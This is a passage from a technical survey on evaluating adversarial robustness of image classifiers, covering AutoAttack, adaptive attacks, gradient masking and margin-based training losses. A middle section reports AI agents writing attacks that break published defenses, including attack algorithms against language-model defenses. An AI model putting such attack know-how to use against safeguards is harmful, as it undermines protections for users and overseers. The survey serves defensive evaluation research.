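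AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 and 2 out of five, and another breaks images 2 and 3. Each alone leaves 60% robust accuracy, but together they leave 40%. Similarly, a 2019 CIFAR-10 model trained with bilateral adversarial training had 31.2% accuracy under the strongest single attack and 29.4% under all four. To save time, AutoAttack runs the attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that survived the earlier ones.

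Running all four attacks also guards against the failure of any one of them. APGD-CE, on the model where it did worst, left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best single attack did. The corresponding gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for APGD-DLR.

### A gap that signals masking

APGD-CE lowers the accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network almost as much as the full set of attacks does. The model of Mądry and colleagues had 44.75% accuracy under APGD-CE and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Feature scattering, a defense from 2019, had 64.42% under APGD-CE and 36.64% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack found adversarial examples within the budget for many images where following the cross-entropy gradient did not.

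Most researchers test their own defenses with PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The published robust accuracy for feature scattering was 60.6%, close to the APGD-CE result but 24 points above the AutoAttack result. A better optimizer doesn't help if the loss it maximizes is misleading. So a large gap between the APGD-CE and AutoAttack results suggests that a model masks its gradients and that its original evaluation was too optimistic.

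Croce and Hein's results tables let us check how well this sign works. On 10 of their 49 deterministic models, accuracy under APGD-CE was more than 10 points higher than under AutoAttack. The published robust accuracy was also more than 10 points too high for nine of those 10, but only 3 points too high for the tenth.

A small gap is less informative, because four other models had gaps below 8 points even though their published figures were more than 10 points too high. The original attacks on these four were weak. The models' gradients worked well enough for APGD-CE alone to reduce accuracy to about 8% or less on all four, against published figures of 15.5% to 34%.

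### The 2020 results as a whole

The 49 models came from recent conference papers and submissions, and covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but one case. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an evaluation that used far more computation, with 180 restarts of PGD.

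The median reduction was 3.9 points, so the typical paper overstated robustness only slightly, though a minority overstated it badly. Several defenses reported as the best available were less robust than the model of Mądry and colleagues. Variants of adversarial training gave the best results, especially those that used additional training data.

The sample wasn't random, because some researchers did not reply to requests for their models or could not supply them. Some published figures also came from only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not drops of 30 points. The counts describe the literature from 2018 to 2020, but researchers still use them as a warning, for example in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026).

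Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

### Attacks designed for one defense

AutoAttack treats every network the same way, whereas in an adaptive attack the attacker looks for the reason that ordinary attacks fail on a particular defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to thirteen defenses that leading machine-learning conferences had recently accepted, chosen to cover different ideas. The attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, and most of the defenses added no robustness compared with a baseline model.

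Nearly all thirteen papers already included adaptive attacks by the defenders. Defenders often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without considering whether it suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers were partly responsible, because those papers showed only the final, successful attack and not the steps that led to it.

They therefore described their whole procedure. They read each paper for possible weaknesses, studied the code, and hypothesized why the original evaluation might have failed. Then they wrote a loss function suited to gradient descent, chose a way to optimize it, and revised both after each attempt. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the defenders' own. The researchers stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when that failed.

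Three known techniques deal with common obstacles:

- Some defenses contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel value to a multiple of 32 levels. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real rounding step when it computes the network's output, but substitutes a smooth function when it computes the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can be the function that returns its input unchanged.
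- Some defenses add randomness, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs.
- Some defenses try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. An attacker can take a normal image from another class and search for a perturbation that makes the network's internal features match that image's features, so that the detector sees nothing unusual.

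Croce and Hein also ran AutoAttack on six randomized models, three of them at two budgets, which gave nine results. On those three, the randomness had little influence, so they attacked without averaging gradients. On the other three, they averaged 20 gradients per step and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie almost on the decision boundary, where a small random change can restore the right answer. All nine results were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

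Tramèr and colleagues draw two other lessons that apply directly to margin-maximizing defenses. First, many evaluations use a loss that doesn't reliably track whether an attack succeeds, so even a perfect optimizer could fail. The ten-class example above shows how this can happen with cross-entropy. Second, many defenses that were combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training cannot reliably find adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

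Tramèr and colleagues did not rule out that a version of some of the ideas behind the defenses might improve robustness, but only a strong adaptive evaluation could show this.

### Attacks written by AI agents

The main conclusion of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) was that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defense, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses it studied. This is a good argument against relying on any fixed set of attacks, including AutoAttack. It is a much weaker argument that attacks couldn't be automated by a program that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it, which nobody had in 2020.

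*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defenses against adversarial examples. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defenses, taken from research code, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions of the images within a set budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10). It succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy.

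The agents worked in four stages, and the counts for the best agent on published defenses in March 2025, which used the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, show where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full iterative attack that succeeds | 11 |

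The largest loss came at the first stage, which is ordinary software work. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. But some failures were the kind Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. When a defense had masked gradients and the agent's steps made no progress, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it a published attack on the same defense did not help much.

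The results improved within months. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4, a newer model, broke 30% of the published defenses, and that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These models are now well behind the best available, so the percentages are best read as a lower bound on what current models could break.

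Some of the defenses may be robust to any attack, so it is unclear how high the success rate could go. The threshold of half the clean accuracy is also arbitrary. The model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so it would narrowly avoid counting as broken. Another model, from a 2019 method for faster adversarial training, has 86.11% and 41.47%, so it would count as broken even though its robustness is nearly the same. Some of the defenses also had published breaks before the benchmark existed, so breaking them again would not be a new discovery.

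Agents have since moved from attacking single defenses to developing general attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they wrote algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones against language-model defenses, mostly by recombining parts of those existing algorithms. Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only well-known tools to break thirteen defenses, and said the hard part was choosing the tools and adapting them to each defense. Agents can now do some of that work, so the claim that it cannot be automated no longer holds in general.

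### What happens when a stronger attack turns up

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as its standard test but does not treat the result as final. It admits a model to its leaderboard only if the model's gradients are not generally zero, it gives the same output each time for the same input, and it does not solve an optimization problem while classifying. Defenses that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model more robust, and no standard attack works reliably on all of them. The organizers run AutoAttack themselves, so submitters must share the trained network or have their result marked as unverified.

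The leaderboard has one column for robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under any known attack. Anyone can submit a stronger attack. The project describes adaptive attacks and AutoAttack as complementary, partly because researchers could tune their defenses, deliberately or not, to a fixed and public set of attacks.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, which is a symptom of masked gradients. The rule came from a k-winners-take-all network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. On another network with the same defense, an adaptive attack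 reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

On the RobustBench page for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, another attack has produced a lower accuracy than AutoAttack for 16 of the 98 robust models. The difference is less than 0.4 points for 12 of them and between 2 and 11 points for the other four, which all contain an unusual component. One of the four is the k-winners-take-all network. Another has a block that solves a differential equation, and its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused adversarial examples made on the network it was built from. AutoAttack's figures for the remaining 82 models may also be too high, since some of those models may never have been tested with a stronger attack.

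The last two of those four networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that inserts an extra operation into an already trained network. RobustBench also lists a CIFAR-100 network with the same addition. In all three cases, the stronger attack was APGD with BPDA (robust accuracy in percent):

| Original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
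| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Each time, AutoAttack showed a gain of 1 to 2 points that disappeared under the stronger attack. The first network would lead the CIFAR-10 table on its AutoAttack score, but it is second because RobustBench ranks models by the best known figure. An AutoAttack score alone can't establish an improvement of a point or two, particularly if the defense adds a new component. Most margin-maximizing defenses change only how a network is trained, and the known corrections to AutoAttack scores are small for networks without added components.

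Another objection is that AutoAttack is too strong to be realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors recognize its perturbations at 8/255 almost perfectly, and that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. Detection matters when a deployed system can reject suspicious images. It doesn't affect the size of a margin, though, because a detectable perturbation still shows how close the image is to the decision boundary.

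## Losses built on a linear margin estimate

The defenses in this section are all modeled on the support vector machine, a linear classifier from the 1990s that chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. As Guo and Zhang (2021) describe in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, it does this by requiring every logit margin to be at least 1 and making the margin's slope as small as possible. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights in much the same way, but it does not enlarge the margins of a deep network.

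In a deep network, the linear margin estimate uses the gradient at each image in place of a linear classifier's single slope. It takes little extra computation, so a training loss can include it for every image.

### A hinge on the estimate

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues proposed the best-known loss of this kind in 2018. For an image x with true class y, the estimated distance to the boundary with a rival class i is

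r_i(x) = ( z_y − z_i ) / ‖ ∇z_y − ∇z_i ‖q,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image and q marks the dual norm. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, write the training loss as ordinary cross-entropy plus a weighted penalty:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · penalty, with penalty = max( 0, γ − r_i(x) ), summed or maximized over the rivals i.

The constant γ is the target distance for each image, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The earlier two-pixel classifier has a logit margin of 2 and a slope of 5 in ℓ2, so the estimate is 0.4 and, with γ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. If the image were misclassified with a logit margin of −1, the estimate would be −0.2 and the penalty 0.7. Once the estimate reaches γ, the penalty is zero and the loss does nothing to increase that image's estimate further. Elsayed and colleagues also applied the penalty to hidden layers,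 treating a layer's activations as if they were the image.

The denominator is already a gradient, so differentiating it during training requires second derivatives, which Elsayed and colleagues thought would take too much computation. They recomputed the denominator at each step but treated it as a constant during backpropagation, the calculation used to update the weights.

With that shortcut, the weight update can increase the estimate only by raising the logit margin. Suppose the network multiplies its last layer by 1.1. The logit margin rises from 2 to 2.2, and with the slope frozen at 5, the estimate appears to rise from 0.4 to 0.44. But the slope has also grown, to 5.5, so the recomputed estimate is still 0.4. The penalty is therefore unchanged, and the next update again pushes the logits up. Nothing in the penalty counteracts this growth, although weight decay and misclassified images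 do.

Elsayed and colleagues tested their networks with the single-step fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it. Under attack, networks trained with their loss outperformed those trained with conventional losses by up to 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet. These attacks do not use the linear margin estimate, so the tests did not depend on the formula behind the loss. But the attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and they can fail against a network that has very large logits or is flat around each image, even if its margins are no larger.

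### How the estimate can be wrong

Suppose that the logit margin along a line leading away from an image is

1 − 0.1δ − 4δ²,

where δ is the distance from the image. At the image the logit margin is 1 and the slope is 0.1, so the linear margin estimate is 1/0.1 = 10. The logit margin actually reaches zero at δ = 0.49. The estimate is about 20 times too large because the function is almost flat at the image and becomes steep soon afterwards. In ℓ∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an estimate of 10 is not even possible, since no perturbation can be larger than 1.

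The error can also go the other way. These four functions all reach zero at exactly 0.5, and the last column gives the penalty for γ = 1:

| Logit margin at distance δ | Slope at the image | Linear estimate | True distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 3δ + 2δ² | 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 − 2δ | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − δ − 2δ² | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 − 0.1δ − 3.8δ² | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

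A network that moved from the first row to the last would eliminate its penalty without moving the boundary at all.

The estimate's errors are unlikely to even partly cancel over many images, because training adjusts the weights to make the estimate large, and it can do so by flattening the function at the training images. A loss that backpropagates through the denominator directly encourages this flattening, since cutting the slope from 1 to 0.1 raises the estimate tenfold.

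Freezing the denominator removes the direct reward for a small slope, but flat spots can still appear because the penalty pushes up the logit margin at the training image without constraining it at nearby points. If the network raises the logit margin more at the image than anywhere nearby, the image ends up at a local maximum, where the slope is zero and the estimate is infinite.

Adversarial training has a similar problem if its attack takes only one step. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) quotes an earlier finding that such training can produce a network whose loss is no longer reliably approximated by a linear function. The one-step attack then fails, and training minimizes the loss without making the network robust. Both methods evaluate the network only through a linear approximation, so training can lower the loss by making that approximation less accurate.

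### Training through DeepFool

Matyasko and Chau (2017), in *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning*, had already extended the support vector machine's objective to deep networks. They proved that their objective is equivalent to robust optimization, which minimizes the loss under the worst perturbation within a size limit.

The two goals coincide in the linear case. A perturbation of size ε can lower the logit margin by at most ε times the slope, so the classifier withstands every perturbation of that size exactly when the logit margin divided by the slope is greater than ε. This reasoning fails for a curved function like the one above, because the slope at the image does not limit how far the logit margin can fall.

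Matyasko and Chau reported better robustness and less overfitting on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they name no attack in the abstract. A year later, they used a different defense in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018). They trained a second network to tell adversarial images from normal ones, and trained the classifier so that its adversarial examples would pass as normal images of the wrong class. They also warned that a network can overfit to the particular attack used in training.

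Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, tried to get a better distance by repeating the linear estimate. They ran DeepFool on each training image and added a penalty on the length of the perturbation Δ it found. For a correctly classified image, the penalty is

exp( −c · ‖Δ‖ / ‖x‖ ),

with c = 25 in most of the small experiments. An image that DeepFool can fool with a perturbation of 2% of the image's own length gets a penalty of 0.61, and one that needs 10% gets 0.08. Most of the effort therefore goes to images close to the boundary. Yan and colleagues had found that a linear penalty let a few very robust images dominate. Misclassified images get the opposite treatment: the penalty grows with their distance from the correct class.

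Deep Defense backpropagates through the whole attack, including the gradients the attack uses. Training can therefore change the slope as well as the logits, which the loss from Elsayed et al. cannot do directly.

But DeepFool's first step is the linear margin estimate, and DeepFool stops as soon as the class changes. In the example with the boundary at 0.49, its first step goes to δ = 10 (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The logit margin there is −400, so the attack succeeds and returns a perturbation 20 times too long. FAB would step back toward the image and keep searching. Yan and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needs one to three steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. When it needs only one, Deep Defense trains on the linear estimate.

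*Deep Defense* measures robustness mainly by the average length of DeepFool's perturbations, but it also uses DeepFool in training. The supplement adds results for the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD, which allow a check on that measure. This table compares each network before and after training with Deep Defense. The lengths are mean ℓ2 norms of the perturbations, and the PGD budget was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

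| Network | DeepFool length | Gain | Carlini-Wagner length | Gain | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.81 → 1.64 | 2.02× | 0.84 → 1.58 | 1.88× | 1.2% → 33.2% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.48 → 2.05 | 1.39× | 1.40 → 1.84 | 1.31× | 26.2% → 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.18 → 0.36 | 2.00× | 0.29 → 0.47 | 1.62× | 21.3% → 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 0.30 → 0.40 | 1.33× | 0.41 → 0.50 | 1.22× | 34.4% → 51.1% |

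Deep Defense's gain is smaller under Carlini-Wagner than under DeepFool on all four networks, as expected if training had partly fitted the networks to DeepFool. But some gain remains under Carlini-Wagner, and PGD accuracy also rises on every network, so Deep Defense probably enlarged margins somewhat.

The second attack, Carlini-Wagner, was weak on CIFAR-10. It found longer perturbations than DeepFool did, both before and after training, although a well-run Carlini-Wagner attack normally finds much shorter ones. Yan and colleagues used the version in a public library, and AttackBench later showed how much the choice of library can affect this attack's results. A stronger attack might therefore have reduced the CIFAR-10 gains further.

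Yan and colleagues also compared Deep Defense with weaker forms of adversarial training, which used a fixed set of DeepFool examples or one-step examples, but not with the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The two CIFAR-10 networks kept 45% and 51% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels. The larger network that Ding and colleagues trained with PGD kept 67.7% at 4 levels.

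### Larger margins for better accuracy

Yan, Guo and Zhang then changed their goal from resisting attacks to making fewer mistakes on ordinary test images. In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019), they argued that a loss should enlarge the smallest margins rather than the average margin, and illustrated the difference with a two-dimensional example.

One class fills a thin vertical strip at x = −1, from y = −4 to y = 2. The other fills a strip at x = 1, from y = −2 to y = 4. A vertical line halfway between them separates the classes with a margin of about 1. Maximizing the average signed distance instead produces a diagonal line, perpendicular to the line between the class centers. The diagonal puts about a sixth of each class on the wrong side, because points far from the boundary count as much as close ones and there are many more of them.

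The method penalizes a correctly classified image only if its DeepFool perturbation is the shortest of its class in the current batch and among the shortest 20% overall. On MNIST, maximizing the average margin raised a small network's test error from 1.79% to 2.26%. Using an exponential penalty to concentrate on the smallest margins lowered it to 0.90%.

They also tested the effect of freezing the denominator. Blocking backpropagation through the gradient, as Elsayed and colleagues did, raised the error on clean images from 0.90% to 1.46%. Their own one-step version of the Elsayed loss did slightly worse. This is good evidence that the shortcut reduces accuracy on clean images, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut reduces robustness. Guo and Zhang later described the Elsayed loss as a simplified and more efficient version of the Yan method, which they had helped to develop. Training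 with the full Yan method took 6 to 14 times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training.

*Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* does report margins, but only as DeepFool measured them:

| Network | DeepFool margin | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.07 → 2.21 | 0.87% → 0.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.10 → 0.22 | 8.20% → 7.62% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 0.11 → 0.18 | 5.75% → 5.61% |
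| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.82 → 1.74 | 23.85% → 23.54% |

The fall in test error does not depend on any attack, so it holds whatever the true margins are. The doubled margins are much less certain, because they were measured only with the attack that the networks trained against. Yan and colleagues knew that stronger attacks existed but chose DeepFool because it took less computation. They relied on their earlier result that resisting DeepFool also helps against Carlini-Wagner. That result supports some gain in margin, but in the 2018 figures the gain was larger against DeepFool than against Carlini-Wagner.

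### Adding one component at a time

In 2025, Brooks and colleagues were the first to test which components of these losses matter under modern attacks. They started from the Elsayed loss and added components of DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training), a later and more complicated method by Xu and colleagues.

They trained only VGG-16 networks, a fairly small and old design that suited the computing power they had. They used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 5,000 for validation, then attacked the trained networks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. To keep the Elsayed loss manageable, they estimated the distance only to the highest-scoring rival class and left out the hidden layers. They also removed weight averaging and 10 million synthetic images from DyART, because these would have hidden the effect of the loss.

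The additions were:

- A burn-in period of ordinary training before the margin penalty starts, so that the network already classifies most images correctly.
- An exponential penalty in place of the hinge. It is exp(−αr)/α for estimated distances r below γ, it is zero above γ, and it ignores misclassified images.
- FAB in place of the linear margin estimate, to measure the distance more accurately.
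- A soft boundary, which replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth combination of all the rival logits and so reduces the cost of running FAB.

For each variant they kept two networks, the one with the best clean accuracy and the one with the best accuracy under APGD-CE. These are the results for the second kind, in percent:

| Training loss | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
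| Cross-entropy only | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsayed loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| + burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| + burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| + burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 1000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| Elsayed loss with FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| Elsayed loss with FAB and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Under APGD-CE alone, the network trained with the best simple loss is almost 16 points more accurate than DyART, and its clean accuracy is 11 points higher. Under AutoAttack, that network classifies only 0.13% of the test images correctly, while DyART's score barely changes.

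A gap of 49 points is far larger than the 10 points that usually indicated masked gradients in Croce and Hein's tests. Large logits are the most likely cause. The penalty with the frozen denominator keeps increasing the logits, and a λ of 1000 makes this effect very strong. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that on many images where an attack had failed, the logit margin was so large that the loss was below 10⁻⁸, which left the attack almost no gradient to follow. A logit margin of about 18 is enough to make the loss this small. Aiming the attack at the second most likely class makes the loss large again, so the attack can proceed.

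Brooks and colleagues did not report the size of the logits or which of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeded, so this explanation remains a guess. A breakdown by attack would have helped to test it. If the targeted DLR attack broke most of the images, large logits would be the probable cause, because the DLR loss does not depend on their scale. If only Square Attack's random search worked, the gradients would have been useless, which would suggest that the loss is flat around the images.

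Their way of choosing networks may have made the masking worse. They stopped training when accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack on validation images was highest, then picked the settings with the best APGD-CE score. Both steps favor networks that resist attacks that follow the loss gradient, and a network trained with this loss can do that either by being robust or by hiding its gradient.

### What the 2025 study can support

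Brooks and colleagues concluded from the APGD-CE column that burn-in and the exponential penalty improve robustness. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the gains are negligible, at 0.13 points or less. The additions might still have moved the boundary a little. An accuracy of zero at 8/255 means that every margin is at most 8 levels, and it would still be zero if margins had grown from half a level to 3. A minimum-norm attack, or AutoAttack at a smaller budget, would have shown whether the margins grew.

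Surprisingly, replacing the linear estimate with the more accurate distance from FAB lowered accuracy under APGD-CE from 14.29% to 5.40%.

But this result is hard to interpret because both networks scored zero under AutoAttack. A lower APGD-CE score could mean that the FAB version was less robust, or only that it masked its gradients less. Scores also varied widely within a single variant. The two networks that Brooks and colleagues kept for FAB with a soft boundary scored 2.80% and 25.70%, and the two for burn-in scored 13.30% and 27.64%, so differences of 10 or 15 points between variants may come from the choice of settings.

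Another reason a more accurate distance might not help on its own is that the hinge has the same slope everywhere below γ, so an image just below γ counts as much as one far below it. A more accurate distance changes which images the loss still acts on, but it does not correct the direction in which the loss pushes the weights.

Brooks and colleagues credit that direction for DyART's success. Ding and colleagues had shown that, to enlarge a margin, training has to reduce the loss at the nearest point on the boundary rather than at the image. In the curved example, suppose one change to the weights adds 0.1 to the logit margin at the image and nothing at the boundary. The linear margin estimate rises from 10 to 11, but the boundary stays at 0.49. Another change adds 0.1 at the boundary and nothing at the image. The slope there is about 4, so the boundary moves out by 0.1/4 = 0.025, to about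 0.51, while the linear estimate remains 10. The first change would lower a loss built on the estimate, but only the second makes the image safer.

This argument is mathematically convincing, but the experiment doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. No variant adds the accurate margin gradient to the Elsayed loss without changing anything else. DyART also differs from the closest FAB variant in its penalty, its λ and its treatment of misclassified images. Brooks and colleagues only "suspect" in their results that the gradient explains the difference, but they list it as a finding in their conclusions.

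The other DyART network suggests that an accurate margin gradient does not guarantee robustness, though it may well be necessary for a loss of this kind. This network was trained with the same method but a different learning rate or batch size, and was chosen for its clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 84.89% on clean inputs, 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack, and it shows the same sign of masking as the simple losses.

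The study used one architecture and did not repeat its runs. DyART's 33.24% shows that it is more robust than the simple losses, but without an adversarially trained VGG-16 for comparison, the study does not show whether DyART is better than the standard defense. The zero scores are for the simplified Elsayed loss. Adding penalties on the hidden layers might have changed them, although those penalties would use the same kind of linear estimate.

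### The dispute over CLEVER

The linear margin estimate uses the gradient at one point, while the CLEVER score (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) samples gradients from a region around the image. A 2018 dispute over the score showed that sampling more gradients does not remove the problem.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, explain the idea. Let L be the steepest slope of the logit margin anywhere within a distance R of the image. A perturbation δ inside that region can lower the logit margin by at most L · ‖δ‖, so the answer cannot change within

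min( logit margin / L , R ).

In the curved example with R = 0.5, the steepest slope is 0.1 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.1. The formula gives 1/4.1 = 0.24, which is below the true distance of 0.49. The linear estimate was 10 because it used the slope at the image, the flattest point in the region.

The formula gives a lower bound if L is known. Nobody can compute L for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It computes gradients at random points in the region, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, to estimate the steepest slope from the largest gradients.

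This estimate fails when a rounding function is put in front of a fragile network, as Goodfellow did, because the random points miss the sudden jumps in the function's output. CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite steepest slope, which excludes sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very narrow ramp. The function then satisfies the condition, and its true L is enormous, but random points almost never land on a ramp.

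He also argued that the condition cannot hold on a real computer, because finite precision turns every function that isn't constant into a series of small jumps. Units inside a network can also saturate until their gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the score is wrong.

Weng and colleagues, who include some of CLEVER's designers, replied that CLEVER uses logits rather than probabilities, so saturation of the final layer doesn't affect it. They added that random sampling should avoid masking confined to the area right around the image. For rounding and similar steps, they adopted BPDA, which here means calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there. They argued that this is legitimate because CLEVER is a tool for designers who know what their network contains.

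They tested the repair on an ImageNet network with 100 images. One version of the network reduced each color value from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. For the most likely wrong class, the CLEVER score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with the reduced colors and 0.115 with compression, so the masking steps no longer raised the score. All three scores were below 0.206, the average length of the perturbations that a Carlini-Wagner attack found on the original network.

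The reply also introduced a version of the score that takes curvature into account. With b for the slope at the image, a for the largest curvature in the region and m for the logit margin, the distance is

( −b + √(b² + 2am) ) / a.

In the curved example, where b = 0.1, a = 8 and m = 1, the formula gives 0.49, which is exactly the true distance because the function is quadratic. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar averages for the most likely wrong class, 0.024 and 0.026. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.101, about four times as much. Even if the scores were true bounds, they would therefore leave the margin quite uncertain.

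BPDA handles the rounding example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the masking could remove it. His stronger objection was about masking that nobody has noticed. Using logits prevents saturation at the output but not inside the network. BPDA helps only once someone has identified the step to replace, and a network that training has flattened around every image has no rounding step to find. Weng and colleagues limit their claim to cases in which backpropagation does not fail.

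## Margins between class centers in feature space

The last layer of a network works on features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from an image. Two defenses from 2019 train the network so that the features of images in the same class form a tight cluster and the clusters of different classes lie far apart. Distances between features are easy to compute, so a loss can control them directly, without the linear margin estimate. The defenses are meant to prevent a small change to an image from moving its features from one cluster to another.

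### Fixed centers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, picked a center μ for each class before training and never moved it. If an image of class y has features z, its Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss is half the squared distance to its center:

MMC loss = ½ · ‖z − μ_y‖₂².

The trained network assigns an image to the class whose center is nearest to the image's features. All the centers have length 10 and are as evenly spread as possible. They form an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, any two centers are √(200 + 200/9) ≈ 14.9 apart. The boundary between two classes in feature space runs halfway between their centers, so features exactly at a center are 7.45 from the boundary.

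The motivation for the loss was earlier theoretical work, which had found that robust learning can need far more training data than ordinary learning. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, and Pang and colleagues argue that it therefore lets features spread thinly through the space. They wanted to pack the features densely, so that each image would have many neighbors of its own class. They prove that the density around a center rises steeply as the loss falls. But this result describes the features of training images, and an attacker can choose an image whose features land somewhere else.

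The published results looked good for a method that needs little extra computation. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network trained with the MMC loss had 93.6% clean accuracy and 31.4% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. The same network trained with cross-entropy had 2.9% accuracy under attack. A 32-layer network trained with the MMC loss had 24.8% accuracy under attack with evenly spaced centers and 18.4% with centers in random directions, which suggested that the even spacing helped.

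### Learned centers

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, let the centers move during training. With features f, centers w and k classes, their prototype conformity loss for one image is

‖f − w_y‖₂ − 1/(k−1) · Σ over j ≠ y of ( ‖f − w_j‖₂ + ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ ).

The first term pulls the features toward their own center. The sum pushes them away from the other centers and pushes the centers apart. Mustafa and colleagues added this loss to cross-entropy and applied it at three depths of a 110-layer network. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 27.2%, compared with 0.01% for cross-entropy alone. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to 46.7%.

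This loss has no lower limit. If two classes have centers 10 apart and every image's features sit exactly on its class's center, the loss is 0 − (10 + 10) = −20 per image. The network can lower this to −200 by multiplying all its features and centers by 10, but every image still has the same nearest center and is as easy to attack as before. The logit margin has the same weakness. The MMC loss avoids it by fixing the centers, but that doesn't solve the larger problem.

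### From feature distance to input distance

Write g for the map from images to features. Its Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two images. If the features have to move a distance r before the class changes, the reasoning behind the CLEVER score gives

d(x) ≥ r / L.

Both losses encourage a large r, but neither includes L. A network can reduce them by stretching the space between the classes, which does not improve the guarantee.

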